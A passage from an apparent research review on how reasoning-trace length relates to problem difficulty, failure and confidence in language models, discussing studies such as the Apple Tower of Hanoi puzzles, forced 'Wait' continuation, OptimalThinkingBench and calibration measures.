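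The cap also has an opposite effect, because an answer that hits the limit counts as both long and failed. It is unclear which effect is larger. Su and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in another experiment in the same paper, but not for these curves. Xia and colleagues state a cap of 12,800 tokens for training but none for the curve. Their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 9,569 tokens on AIME 2025 after ordinary GRPO training, so a 12,800-token cap could well affect the hardest problems. A cap is unlikely to be the only cause of such drops, since Hu and colleagues describe puzzle experiments in which reasoning effort eventually fell as complexity rose, even though the models had tokens left.

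Errors in the answer key make answers to unsolved problems look shorter on average than they are. When the key is wrong, a model can solve an easy problem correctly and briefly ten times, and the checker will record ten failures. Unsolved problems are rare in these datasets, so a few such errors can noticeably lower their average answer length. DeepScaleR failed all ten attempts on 722 of 7,500 MATH problems and 287 of 7,473 GSM8K problems. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, mislabelled problems could make up about a tenth of the MATH failures and a quarter of the GSM8K failures. On MATH, if DeepScaleR averaged 1,700 tokens on the mislabelled tenth and 6,300 on the rest, the group's average would fall by 460 tokens, even though its answers to the problems it actually failed were no shorter.

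Neither paper reports checking for faulty answer keys. A simple check is to look for problems where ten rollouts all give the same "wrong" answer, since the key may be wrong there. But faulty keys can't easily explain the whole pattern. DeepScaleR's shortest failures on MATH are on problems that the distilled model solved at least once, and a model will seldom match a wrong key by accident.

Drawing only ten rollouts per problem probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. Some problems the model can solve land in the unsolved group by bad luck. If the drop is real, these problems have long answers and raise that group's average, so more rollouts would make the drop deeper. Small groups can still produce a drop by chance, which is a larger worry for Xia and colleagues' curve because its group sizes are unknown.

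More rollouts would also change which problems count as unsolved. *DeepCompress* (2025) finds that shorter responses do better when a model has a single attempt, but longer ones overtake them when one success in many attempts is enough. For one 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, this took as many as 64 attempts. A rare, long attempt may therefore solve some problems that look unsolved after ten rollouts.

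A few extremely short answers could also lower the average length even if most answers stay long. Xia and colleagues' box plots provide some evidence against this. The plots compare a model after ordinary GRPO with one after the paper's own training method, and the paper cites shifts in the medians as a sign that its method reduces overconfidence. This implies that the medians also dropped under ordinary GRPO, which a few outliers would be unlikely to cause. *SHAPE* (2026), a paper on another training method, uses a better design. It plots median lengths and estimates each problem's difficulty from ten rollouts of the base model, so the trained model's own cut-off answers can't affect the estimate. But it covers only 100 problems across five difficulty levels.

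Even a bend that survives all this may not reflect a model's estimate of its chances. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that the first token of a trace affects the length of the rest. Replacing it with a token typical of longer reasoning lengthened what followed, even when the other opening tokens stayed the same. This effect should average out over many rollouts, but a single answer may be short because of a chance first token. Caldarella and colleagues call length "a poor proxy for benchmark difficulty", because many problems that draw long traces are ones that several models can solve with little or no explicit reasoning. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which trace length often reflected how close a problem was to the training data. If unsolved problems are unusual as well as hard, their answers could be short for that reason.

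### Larger models

Three studies from 2026 include much larger models or tasks outside mathematics, and all three find that models write long answers when they fail. The closest to a replication is *MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry questions about molecular structure. A program computes the correct answers from the molecule itself, so faulty answer keys are much less of a concern. The study groups answers from its ten best models, which include DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, by solve rate over three rollouts (0, 33, 67 or 100%). All ten models wrote longer answers at 0% than at 100%.

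That comparison doesn't test the bend, which concerns the 0% group and the next group up, because the paper's text doesn't compare those two. Three rollouts are also too few to isolate problems the model can't solve, since a model that solves a problem one time in three has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. The benchmark would still suit a proper test, because more than 1,000 of its questions received no correct answer from any model.

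*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, compares the lengths of right and wrong answers from selected models of different sizes and providers. Wrong answers were generally longer. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, only seven models hit the limit in more than 1% of evaluations. MiroThinker 1.5 30B hit it most often, in 13% of evaluations. Cut-off answers therefore can't explain much of the difference for most models.

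*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models' reasoning about what other people believe. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B clustered among extremely long answers, most clearly on the most complex of the paper's three benchmarks. If models generally gave up early on the hardest problems, the clustering should have been weaker there. But a benchmark mixes problems a model never solves with ones it sometimes solves, so its overall results could still hide a drop in answer length on the problems the model never solves.

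He et al. do group problems by solve rate, using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they put all solve rates from 0 to 0.25 into one group. These studies neither contradict the bend nor confirm it in a larger model. The direct evidence is still Xia et al.'s curve and three of Su et al.'s four curves, which come from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

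## Experiments that vary difficulty or the amount of reasoning

Problems grouped by solve rate can differ in more than difficulty. To avoid this, experimenters can enlarge one puzzle a step at a time, or keep the problems fixed and change how long the model reasons about them.

### Puzzles that grow one step at a time

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, each with a size N that the experimenters could raise without changing the rules.

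| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | Roughly proportional to N |
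| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N |

An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves and a ten-disk one takes 1,023. A simulator checked every move, so the results don't depend on an answer key. The researchers drew 25 samples per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

As the puzzles got larger and harder, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at first wrote longer reasoning traces. Near the size where a model's accuracy collapsed to almost zero, its traces began to get shorter, even though most were well below the length limit. They shortened most sharply in o3-mini and least sharply in Claude.

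This is the best controlled evidence that models write less on problems they can't solve, and it covers commercial models as well as open ones. The method could exaggerate the fall in length, because Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format. If responses cut off at 64,000 tokens contained no list of moves, this filter would have removed them, and the averages for large puzzles would lack their longest traces.

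The researchers also examined Claude's reasoning traces. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which is overthinking in the usual sense. On medium puzzles, it found the correct solution late. On the largest, it never found one, and it often fixed on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of the trace on it. Xia and colleagues also blame too little exploration, but here Claude stopped exploring long before the trace ended.

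### Objections to the accuracy collapse

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the design of the experiments caused the failures. Most of the argument concerns accuracy. A full Tower of Hanoi answer takes about ten tokens per move, so answers for more than 12 disks don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes. But the models were already failing at around eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

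Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. The models were very accurate and answered in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for firm numbers. They evidently know the method. Consistent with this, Shojaee and colleagues found that including the algorithm in the prompt did not change the point at which accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps.

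Small errors could add up to this collapse. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Its first mistake on a large puzzle would come after about 100 moves on average, and Shojaee and colleagues find the first mistake at roughly that point with ten disks. But the error rate probably rises with the size of the puzzle, since Claude was nearly perfect with five disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, so random sampling isn't the main cause.

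None of this explains why the traces get shorter. A model that slips on move 40 can still write out the other 215.

### Objections to the fall in effort

Two objections bear on the fall. The first is that models cut long answers short even when they could continue. Lawsen cites a response that states the pattern and then breaks off "to avoid making this too long". If that is typical, the traces are short because the models avoid writing out long lists, so short traces need not indicate overconfidence. This explanation is plausible for Tower of Hanoi, where the answer roughly doubles in length with each added disk, but much less so for Checker Jumping, where the collapse comes at 24 moves.

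The second objection is that the original study included River Crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. Accuracy on these cases is therefore always zero, and a short trace could mean that the model had detected that the puzzle was unsolvable. The revised study keeps only sizes below six. Models still mostly fail with three pairs, which take 11 moves to solve, and with larger numbers, but too few sizes remain to easily establish a rise and fall in trace length on this puzzle.

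Lawsen also criticizes the Blocks World test because the prompt asked for the shortest solution while the checker accepted any valid one. If anything, that would make the traces longer.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the model did not have to give one very long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks, and the total number of tokens still dropped there. The total drops partly because an early mistake ends the run, so the researchers prefer the average number of tokens per request, which they report also fell. This counts against the first objection, at least for this model.

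Other versions of the experiment did not show this fall. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they struggled with four or more disks but still wrote long outputs, often moving the same disks back and forth. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini used the most tokens on the two settings where it did worst, four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. It used few tokens to solve 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) gives another case where the format matters. It cites earlier tests in which people spent up to 13 times longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while models barely increased their token use. When the models it tested had to act one step at a time, their output grew with difficulty, but the extra tokens did not produce paths that followed more of the rules.

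### Newer models

No published study appears to have rerun the full Apple puzzle set on models from 2026. *LEAD* (2026) reuses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but it supplies the best strategy in the prompt and compares ways of executing it. The closest evidence on reasoning effort comes from other tasks.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) grades mathematics problems by solvability, from level 0, which serves for calibration, to level 3. Correct solutions are rare above level 0. Three models wrote less in their failed attempts as difficulty rose:

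| Model | Tokens in failed attempts, level 0 | Tokens in failed attempts, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 19,900 |

This compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, unlike the curves by solve rate. The models also switched strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, and the paper concludes that they abandon each approach sooner. Token use did not fall for every model. Over all attempts, Kimi K2.6's average rose from 59,200 tokens at level 0 to 64,100 at level 3, and GLM 5.1's rose from 56,100 to 59,400. Averages over all attempts hide part of any fall, because the successes at level 0 are short. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the drop is 8,000 tokens over all attempts, compared with 24,300 over wrong answers alone.

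A failed attempt of 73,900 tokens is hardly hasty, even if it is comparatively short. *TopoBench* (2026) similarly found that DeepSeek V3.2 worked at length on hard topological puzzles before giving up. It collected 900 attempts and used another model to find those in which DeepSeek openly gave up. These were 1.23 times as long as the other failures, and none was shorter than 22,000 tokens. Harder puzzles produce both more surrenders and longer traces, so giving up and trace length may not be directly linked. The result also doesn't rule out overconfidence in Xia and colleagues' sense. An overconfident attempt would end in a wrong answer without admitting defeat, so it would be counted among the other failures, whose lengths vary much more.

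Current commercial models also often produce long reasoning when they fail. When Claude Opus 4.6 translated a logic textbook into formal definitions and proofs, the median length of its reasoning was four to six times greater in failed attempts than in successful ones, according to *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026).

### Forcing a model to continue

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to reason past the point where they would normally stop. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, the researchers suppressed the end marker, added the word "Wait", and let the model continue. To shorten the reasoning below its normal length, they limited the number of thinking tokens.

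In the case they describe in most detail, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. All three models showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute both halves of the curve to growing randomness in the model's answers. They illustrate this with a model whose answers lie along a line and follow a normal distribution, while the reward is a bell curve around the right answer. If D is the distance between the two centres and V is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

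$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}} \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2V}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is highest when V = D². If the answers cluster tightly in the wrong place, some extra spread brings more of them near the right answer, but spread beyond V = D² scatters them too widely. If they cluster close to the right answer, extra spread only lowers accuracy. On this view, the early gain in accuracy comes from luck rather than better reasoning.

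In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the answers became more varied as the traces grew longer. This is consistent with the theory, but it would happen too if the model dropped correct answers for some other reason. Answers to mathematics problems also don't lie on a line, and near misses don't get partial credit.

The drop in accuracy at very long reasoning lengths may also result more from the method than from long reasoning in general. In ordinary traces, "Wait" often comes before a correction, so repeating it ten times after a correct answer may be enough to make the model change that answer.

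### Effort settings on commercial models

Many commercial models have a setting for how much they reason, so experimenters can vary the amount without inserting text. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) varied this setting on 14 basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, but wrote about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with reasoning off, rose to 93%, and returned to 92% at its maximum budget.

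Srivastava and colleagues infer from these flat lines that models cannot adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of a problem, but this doesn't follow. A model at 97% has almost no room to improve, and if o3 uses only 8% more tokens on an easy sum when set to high effort, it may be adjusting rather well. The numbers are also less reliable than they look. The researchers used 100 samples for commercial models and 1,000 for open ones, and elsewhere in the paper Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only 55%, apparently in part because it often didn't follow the answer format.

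The paper's comparison of two open 14-billion-parameter models is better evidence of overthinking. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 78.9% accuracy, while Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens and 72.2%. When the researchers capped Phi-4-reasoning at 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell to 53.5%, so it could not do the same work with that few tokens.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, the study of reasoning about other people's beliefs, reports a sharper decline. On its hardest benchmark, o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. Reasoning effort made little difference on the two easier benchmarks. However, the study limited output to 2,048 tokens. If that limit includes hidden reasoning, o3 at high effort would often have run out of tokens before answering.

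The same limit casts doubt on two other results from the study. Researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its accuracy on the hardest benchmark from 48.1% to 70.6%. This gain would be expected if many of the unrestricted attempts never reached an answer. DeepSeek-R1's long incorrect responses on that benchmark cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so the study's limit may have cut many of them off.

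Results from 2026 mostly favour higher effort, with some exceptions. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on tasks in which they operate a computer. Going from low to high effort raised five models' scores, left four unchanged, and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 13.5% to 3.0%. Gemini's reasoning went in loops that used up its moves, and it reached the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

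*CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out physical mechanisms from images. High effort raised the score of Sol, presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect on Sol also varied by task. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on a driven pendulum and fell from 70% to 50% on a test of stress in transparent materials. Each task had only ten episodes, so the drop could easily be chance.

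Low effort can use more tokens per solved task than higher effort, because failed attempts also use tokens. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort helped both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 complete more tasks. In one of the two conditions tested, Claude used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

### Whether more reasoning rescues failed problems

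A rise in average accuracy gives a lower bound on how many problems extra reasoning corrects. When the accuracy of Ghosal and colleagues' model rose from 82.2% to 87.3%, at least 5.1% of the problems must have changed from wrong to right, more than a quarter of those it had failed. Between 1,100 and 15,980 tokens, at least 17% of the problems changed from right to wrong. We can't tell from the averages whether the very long traces also corrected some of the remaining failures.

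On *CaveBench*, Sol failed 81 of 200 questions at low effort and 52 at high effort, so it answered at least 29 of those 81 correctly at high effort. Some reasoning is also clearly better than none. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 37.6% of a set of abstract visual puzzles with thinking on and 21.8% with it off.

The model would have solved some of the rescued problems anyway on a second short attempt. A proper test would take problems that the model had failed several times at short length and compare one longer attempt with several new short ones that use the same total number of extra tokens. Ghosal and colleagues come closest to this test. They found that, with a fixed token budget, a majority vote over several independent traces scored up to about 20% higher than a single trace that was forced to continue. But they did not limit the comparison to failed problems,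 and the long traces had "Wait" inserted repeatedly.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that prompts encouraging longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on puzzles that require a model to keep exact track of a changing state. Twelve models, not all of them reasoning models, fell below 50% accuracy once a solution needed somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. On one set of these puzzles, accuracy was 76–94% when models could use tools, compared with 17–42% when they reasoned in text.

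Guo and colleagues explain this with an error rate that grows along the trace. In their model, the chance of a mistake at step d is

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L}$$

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, γ sets how quickly errors grow, and L is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of the state. Their fit puts γ/L at about 0.001, so each step adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of error. By step 30 the model is 3 points more likely to slip than at the start. The numbers come from the overall accuracy curve, not from direct measurement of each step, so the formula is a description that fits more than a tested mechanism. If it is roughly right, a longer trace would not help a model execute such a puzzle and could make things worse.

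None of these experiments isolates the problems that matter most for Xia and colleagues' account, which are those a model fails in every short attempt. *CaveBench* and the early part of Ghosal and colleagues' curve make it plausible that models could solve some of these problems by reasoning longer, while the state-tracking puzzles suggest that models fail other tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

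### Scoring overthinking and underthinking together

A model can avoid overthinking by hardly reasoning at all, so a useful benchmark has to test for underthinking too. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs a set of easy questions with a set of hard ones.

The easy set has 1,327 general questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is, and 133 easy problems from MATH. The general questions cover 72 fields. A language model wrote them, and the researchers kept those that a second run of the model answered correctly all eight times. The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition mathematics problems. The researchers chose puzzle types on which a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning beat a 235-billion-parameter model without it by more than 10 points.

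On the easy set, a right answer with T thinking tokens effectively earns 1 − T/1,000 points, and nothing if T is 1,000 or more. A wrong answer earns nothing. The average of these points, as a percentage, is the easy score E. On the hard set the score H is plain accuracy, with no penalty for length. The combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2EH}{E + H}$$

which stays close to the lower of the two. For GPT-OSS-120B, E is 83.3 and H is 57.9, which gives 2 × 83.3 × 57.9 / 141.2 = 68.3. In the results of October 2025, o3 had the highest score of 33 models:

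| Model | Thinking tokens on easy set | Easy score | Hard accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no thinking | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |

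The combined score depends heavily on the 1,000-token cutoff. Turning reasoning on lets Qwen3-235B solve almost three times as many hard problems but lowers its combined score. With reasoning on and a 10,000-token cutoff, it would score about 82 on easy questions and about 66 combined, not far behind GPT-OSS-120B at about 72. How much it matters that a model spends 1,632 tokens on a trivial question depends on the user's budget and tolerance for delay.

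Claude Sonnet 4 wasted tokens unevenly on easy questions. It used an average of 706 tokens per answer, and if every answer had been that long, its score on these questions would have been about 29. It actually scored 71.3, so most of its answers must have been far shorter and a minority very long.

The hard set measures only accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about underthinking than its name suggests. Magistral Small averaged 16,788 tokens on it and scored 42.9%, but the score doesn't distinguish a model that stopped too soon from one that reasoned at length and failed. The set also includes, by design, only puzzle types where reasoning helps.

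### How current models spend their tokens

o3's lead comes from using few tokens on easy questions and still solving hard ones, and the strongest recent models seem to go further in the same direction. *TuringSpace* (2026) ran ten models at medium effort on interactive spatial puzzles. Models that thought more succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.75 between the logarithm of thinking tokens and the success rate. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. *CLASHarness* found a similar correlation of −0.70 across its ten models.

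These correlations do not mean that thinking lowers accuracy. The same puzzle is harder for a weaker model, so that model reasons for longer, and in *CLASHarness* higher effort improved half of the models when each was compared with itself. The correlations do show that token counts are a poor way to compare effort across models.

Comparisons within a model better show whether it adjusts its reasoning to the problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gave arithmetic problems to OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort, and compared their token counts with people's response times. Token counts rose with the difficulty of the calculation, and this relationship was stronger in the larger model. For example, people take longer on sums written in digits when they require carrying, and GPT-OSS-120B used significantly more tokens on these sums at all three settings, while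 GPT-OSS-20B did not. Both models presumably solve nearly all such sums, so the experiment can't show whether token use still rises with difficulty on problems they fail.

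## Whether short wrong answers show misplaced confidence

Xia and colleagues blame short wrong answers on models overestimating their ability, but they report no measure of confidence in the main text. A model could also write a short wrong answer with low confidence in it.

### What else could make a wrong answer short

A model may lack a theorem that the problem requires, run out of approaches, and answer with whatever it has so far. It may stop early because it is making no progress. It may repeat a memorised answer to a similar problem, for example when it is given a well-known puzzle with one number changed. Or it may miss the difficulty and solve an easier problem than the one it was given.

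These causes predict different results when researchers measure confidence:

| Cause | Confidence in the final answer | Answer if interrupted early in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated ability | High | Settles before the work supports it |
| Missing knowledge | Low, if the model can tell it is guessing | Keeps changing |
| Giving up | Low | Unsettled until the end |
| Memorised guess | High | Already the final answer, before any reasoning |
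| Unnoticed difficulty | About as high as on easy problems | Settles as fast as on easy problems |

High confidence on unsolved problems would fit Xia and colleagues' account, but it would also fit memorised guesses and unnoticed difficulty. Low confidence would be evidence against all three explanations.

The test also needs a baseline. Every answer to an unsolved problem is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high and even a cautious model would look overconfident. A fairer test would check whether the model is more confident at a solve rate of 0 than at 0.2, which mirrors the length-based definition.

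### Three measures of confidence

Perplexity measures how probable the model found its own text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t. If every token had a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would be 1/0.8 = 1.25, and at 0.5 it would be 2. Lower values mean more confidence, but mostly in wording and routine algebra. The final answer is a few tokens out of thousands, so a model can be torn between two answers and still have low perplexity.

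Measures built from token probabilities can also depend on length. *U-Space* (2026) keeps the question and answer fixed and pads the trace with text that should not change the model's certainty. Some uncertainty scores then rise and others fall, depending on how they combine the token probabilities. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that average token probability rises during GRPO training ("confidence inflation"), so perplexity is a poor way to compare models at different stages of training.

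Stated confidence is simpler. The prompt asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100%, and researchers compare the numbers with the results. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It states 90% confidence in six of them and gets three right, and 60% in the other four and gets two right. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

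A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't rule out misplaced confidence on hard problems. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is 70 points too high on the problems it never solves.

Researchers can also stop a trace partway and make the model answer, as in the studies of redundant reasoning. If the early answers match the model's own final answer, the model has already committed to it. Comparing them with the answer key instead measures whether the model is on course to answer correctly. The distinction matters most on problems the model fails to solve, where it can commit to a wrong answer immediately and keep it.

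The meaning of a confidence score also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which is about whether its particular answer is right. Xia and colleagues' account concerns the model's estimate of its ability, but most studies measure confidence at the end, when a model that started out confident could be in doubt.

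### Perplexity on unsolved problems

Su and colleagues measured perplexity at each solve rate for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models whose answer lengths they plotted. Only DeepScaleR on GSM8K looked more confident at a solve rate of 0 than at 0.2. For the other three model-dataset pairs, perplexity fell steadily as problems got easier, so the models were least confident on the problems they never solved.

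The two MATH results fit the overconfidence account least well. As the solve rate fell from 0.2 to 0, both models' answers got shorter and their perplexity rose. That combination would be expected if the models lacked knowledge or gave up, but not if their confidence was misplaced.

This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. In Su and colleagues' plots of individual questions, perplexity falls in much the same range at every solve rate, but the hard problems have more extreme high values. A few very hesitant answers could therefore account for the rise in average perplexity, while the model is about as confident on a typical unsolved problem as on an easy one.

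The exception is doubtful too. DeepScaleR has few unsolved problems on GSM8K, and some may be easy ones that it answered correctly, with good reason to be confident, but that were marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. But the distilled model has only about a hundred more unsolved problems on GSM8K and doesn't look more confident on them, so faulty keys are only a possible cause.

### What models say about their own answers

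In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for a best guess and a confidence score. The table shows five of them on 60 AIME problems, each attempted five times. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
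| Qwen2.5-32B (conventional) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B (the distillation plus reinforcement learning) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (conventional) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 |

A model can lower its ECE just by getting more answers right. If a model always stated 90% confidence, its ECE would fall from about 0.80 to 0.24 as its accuracy rose from 9.7% to 65.7%, which is close to the improvement from Qwen2.5-32B to the distilled model. Skywork's result is more persuasive, because it has a lower ECE than the distilled model despite solving fewer problems. The AUROC figures also show that DeepSeek-R1 usually states less confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

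Zeng and colleagues also compared confidence with trace length on two sets of science questions. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, which gives some support to the idea that a short answer is a confident one. But calibration error was fairly steady for traces under 10,000 tokens and rose modestly for longer ones in the smaller models, so short traces weren't especially overconfident. The comparison pools all questions, though, and most short traces may come from easy ones, so the average could hide a minority of short, confident failures.

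*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that output length predicted correctness on MATH-500 about equally well in reasoning models (average AUROC 0.872) and conventional models (0.878). In all eight models, AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the researchers applied the length-based predictor outside the domain on which they had fitted it. Length is therefore a reasonable guide to correctness on familiar kinds of problems, but less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

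According to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models are better calibrated than conventional ones but seldom state a confidence below 55%. This bias would make them look badly overconfident on problems they never solve, however long or short their responses. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the confidence expressed in traces with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. How closely they match depends more on which estimate is used than on trace length, and has no simple relationship with length.

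### Confidence as the reasoning budget grows

If short reasoning caused overconfidence, longer reasoning should reduce it, but the few direct tests don't show this. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that forcing models to reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident on climate and health questions. The models had to judge how confident experts are in a claim. With reasoning, they reached at most 48.7% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when they could search for evidence. On this task the models mainly lacked information, which longer reasoning can't supply.

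*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that a model settles on a hypothesis in its first few tokens and builds on it in later ones, and that the accumulating consistent text raises confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. The paper predicted that expected calibration error would fall and then rise as the token budget grew. In Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model answering 47 trick questions, it instead fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 across budgets of about 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. The paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. This error can't be smaller than that overall gap, so the figures conflict, and the experiment provides little evidence for or against the proposed mechanism.

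If the mechanism were real, it would still matter for Xia and colleagues' proposal, because longer answers to unsolved problems would reduce overconfidence as they define it while the model's actual confidence in its wrong answers went up.

### Settling on an answer early

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested for early commitment by cutting each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, having the model answer several times from each, and recording how often those answers matched its final one. If agreement rises along the trace, the reasoning seems to contribute to the answer. If agreement is high from the start, the model may have picked its answer first and written the reasoning to fit.

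In one example, James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the question is which idea he might dislike. In its trace, the model reasons that he would favour a "control model", then answers "manual". From the start of the trace, at least 92% of the trial answers were also "manual".

Gai and colleagues used another language model to count logical flaws in traces from two 32-billion-parameter models. On commonsense questions, traces with premature confidence had an average of 0.47 flaws, against 0.17 for the others. The relative gap was much smaller on graduate science questions (2.78 against 2.50) and multi-step puzzles (1.14 against 1.05). Their measure of premature confidence depends on whether agreement rises, not on how high it starts, so it may also flag traces in which the model wavers throughout.

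The paper concludes that premature confidence grows with difficulty, but its evidence comes from experiments that compare the trial answers with the answer key. The score is a weighted sum of the match rates at six points in the trace, with weights falling from 0.5 at the start to −0.5 at the end. A model that steadily approaches the right answer, matching the key 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the time, scores −0.70. A model that has the right answer from the start scores 0, and so does one that never finds it. On a harder version of an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the average score rose from −0.276 to −0.018. Accuracy also dropped from 79.2% to 19.1%, so the increase in wrong answers could explain most of the change.

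Discouraging early commitment did help in training. Gai and colleagues subtracted this score from the GRPO advantage, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of that gain came from credit for wrong attempts that reached the right answer along the way. When they applied the change only to correct attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points.

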